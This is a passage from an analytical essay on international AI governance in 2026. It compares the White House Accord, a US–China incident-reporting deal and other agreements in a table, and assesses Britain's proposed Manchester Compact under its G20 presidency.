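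The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments between the president and AI companies, followed on 29 September. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

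The Accord is not an international agreement, because the United States is the only state in it. But it has named parties, specific tasks and dates, and neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration has all three. It could also make an international agreement easier, since a treaty requiring outside audits would cost American companies little if they already had auditors. Nobody can judge the Accord until its first deadlines pass and somebody publishes what the auditors find.

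The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly, on the alert system for AI incidents that Lim and Kok described. By October the Center on International Cooperation was calling it a narrow US–China deal. It is the only agreement whose membership comes close to the founding group in Scher and colleagues' treaty. It involves sharing information but no restraint, and other states lose nothing by being left out. The deal will be tested when one government has an incident it would prefer to hide.

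The United States has mostly discussed supply chains with its allies. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, and India joined in February 2026. The nine-government pact of November 2026 has a similar purpose. These groups control what an AI safety club would most want to offer or withhold, but governments can join them without testing any AI models.

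### Founders, leverage and duties compared

| Agreement | Founding group | What it could withhold | Change required to join | Growth, and whether we can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Both powers and 26 other countries | Nothing | None | Successor texts reached over 80 countries; little effect on governments |
| Network of testing institutes, 2024 | United States and partners | Testing methods | Run an institute | Ten members throughout 2025; useful, but no duty to act on results |
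| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | Mostly European states, and the United States | Nothing | Small, once in force | 10 signatories to 17 by the end of 2025; not in force then |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation, proposed 2025 | China, inviting every state | Computing, training | None in the proposal | Too recent |
| G20 principles, September 2026 | Both powers, with other large economies | Nothing | None | Too recent |
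| Nordic call, September 2026 | Willing states | Chipmaking machines, though it does not propose to | None | 20 countries to 21 in a day; too recent |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | United States and its companies | Nothing specified | Safety teams and auditors | Six companies have accepted the deadlines; too recent |
| US–China incident deal, 2026 | The two powers | Incident reports | Disclose incidents | Two members by design; too recent |
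| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Willing states and some companies | Chipmaking machines, though it does not propose to | Some disclosure, loosely worded | Six states to nine in a day; too recent |

The number of signatories, in the last column, is a poor measure of commitment. An increase within a day of publication reflects how quickly leaders' offices responded. The New Delhi text had more signatories but required almost nothing of them, and the Climate Club also grew by requiring very little. The table omits the EU's AI Act because a state can join it only by joining the EU or the European Economic Area, but unlike any of the arrangements listed, the Act combines a binding safety duty with a penalty.

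### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit in December 2026. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs what a global AI deal should contain.

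*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the Manchester Compact and sets out four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve science and medicine and be kept from bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish proposals for international standards before the Miami meeting.

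A letter from the institute prompted the announcement. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), Burnham quotes the letter's warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them. He also says that the authorities received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He calls the four principles the start of a conversation and says that Britain has no monopoly on wisdom. The independent experts in the third principle might work inside the companies' laboratories, which would be a real change in the companies' conduct if they had to accept it.

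The plan could mean that the G20 adopts the Compact by consensus, with both powers inside, or that Britain gathers the states that are ready and lets the rest join later. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, uses the phrase "coalition of the willing" and says that Burnham hopes to unite rich countries around common standards. Politico cites the precedent of Gordon Brown, who as G20 chair in 2009 brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation. Brown had an advantage, because the financial crisis had already hurt every government involved.

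Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House in December, supports using the presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. The estimate quoted earlier supports this view, since all other countries together have only about 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. An agreement that covered only them would leave most of the danger unaddressed.

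Two Chatham House papers also make the smaller start look less futile. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends drafting treaty frameworks in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly after a crisis. A coalition could write and test such a text while the United States and China were still refusing it. It would have to leave them room to change the text, however, to avoid the mistake the six made over fishing.

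Britain has more to offer than most willing states. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain's AI Security Institute is among the most experienced testers of frontier models. But Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries without asking for anything in return. This makes sense if the aim is to make every country's AI safer, but it gives up the main reward Britain could have offered states for joining an agreement.

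*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This order is unusual, because the early rule-makers in aviation, nuclear power and food safety regulated at home first, so they could show others rules that already worked. Britain would be asking other governments to accept duties that it has not yet imposed on Google DeepMind. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

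A version of the Compact that both the United States and China might sign is easier to imagine than it was a year ago. American companies are due to have outside auditors by the end of December, a leading Chinese laboratory tests for extreme risks before release, and the two governments have dealt with each other over incidents. Under such a version, each country could agree to make its developers accept audits and to share a summary of the results. This would avoid the global body that Washington rejects, but it would be much weaker than a cap on training, and each country would have to trust the other's auditors.

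Time may be the larger obstacle. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reports that the Manchester summit is due in November 2027 but thinks the timetable could change dramatically. That date is eleven months away, and Finke estimated the whole American lead over China at seven months. The Miami meeting offers an earlier sign. If the institute's proposed standards contain a figure that an inspector could check, and the United States and China agree to discuss it, Britain will have started something that the previous summits did not.
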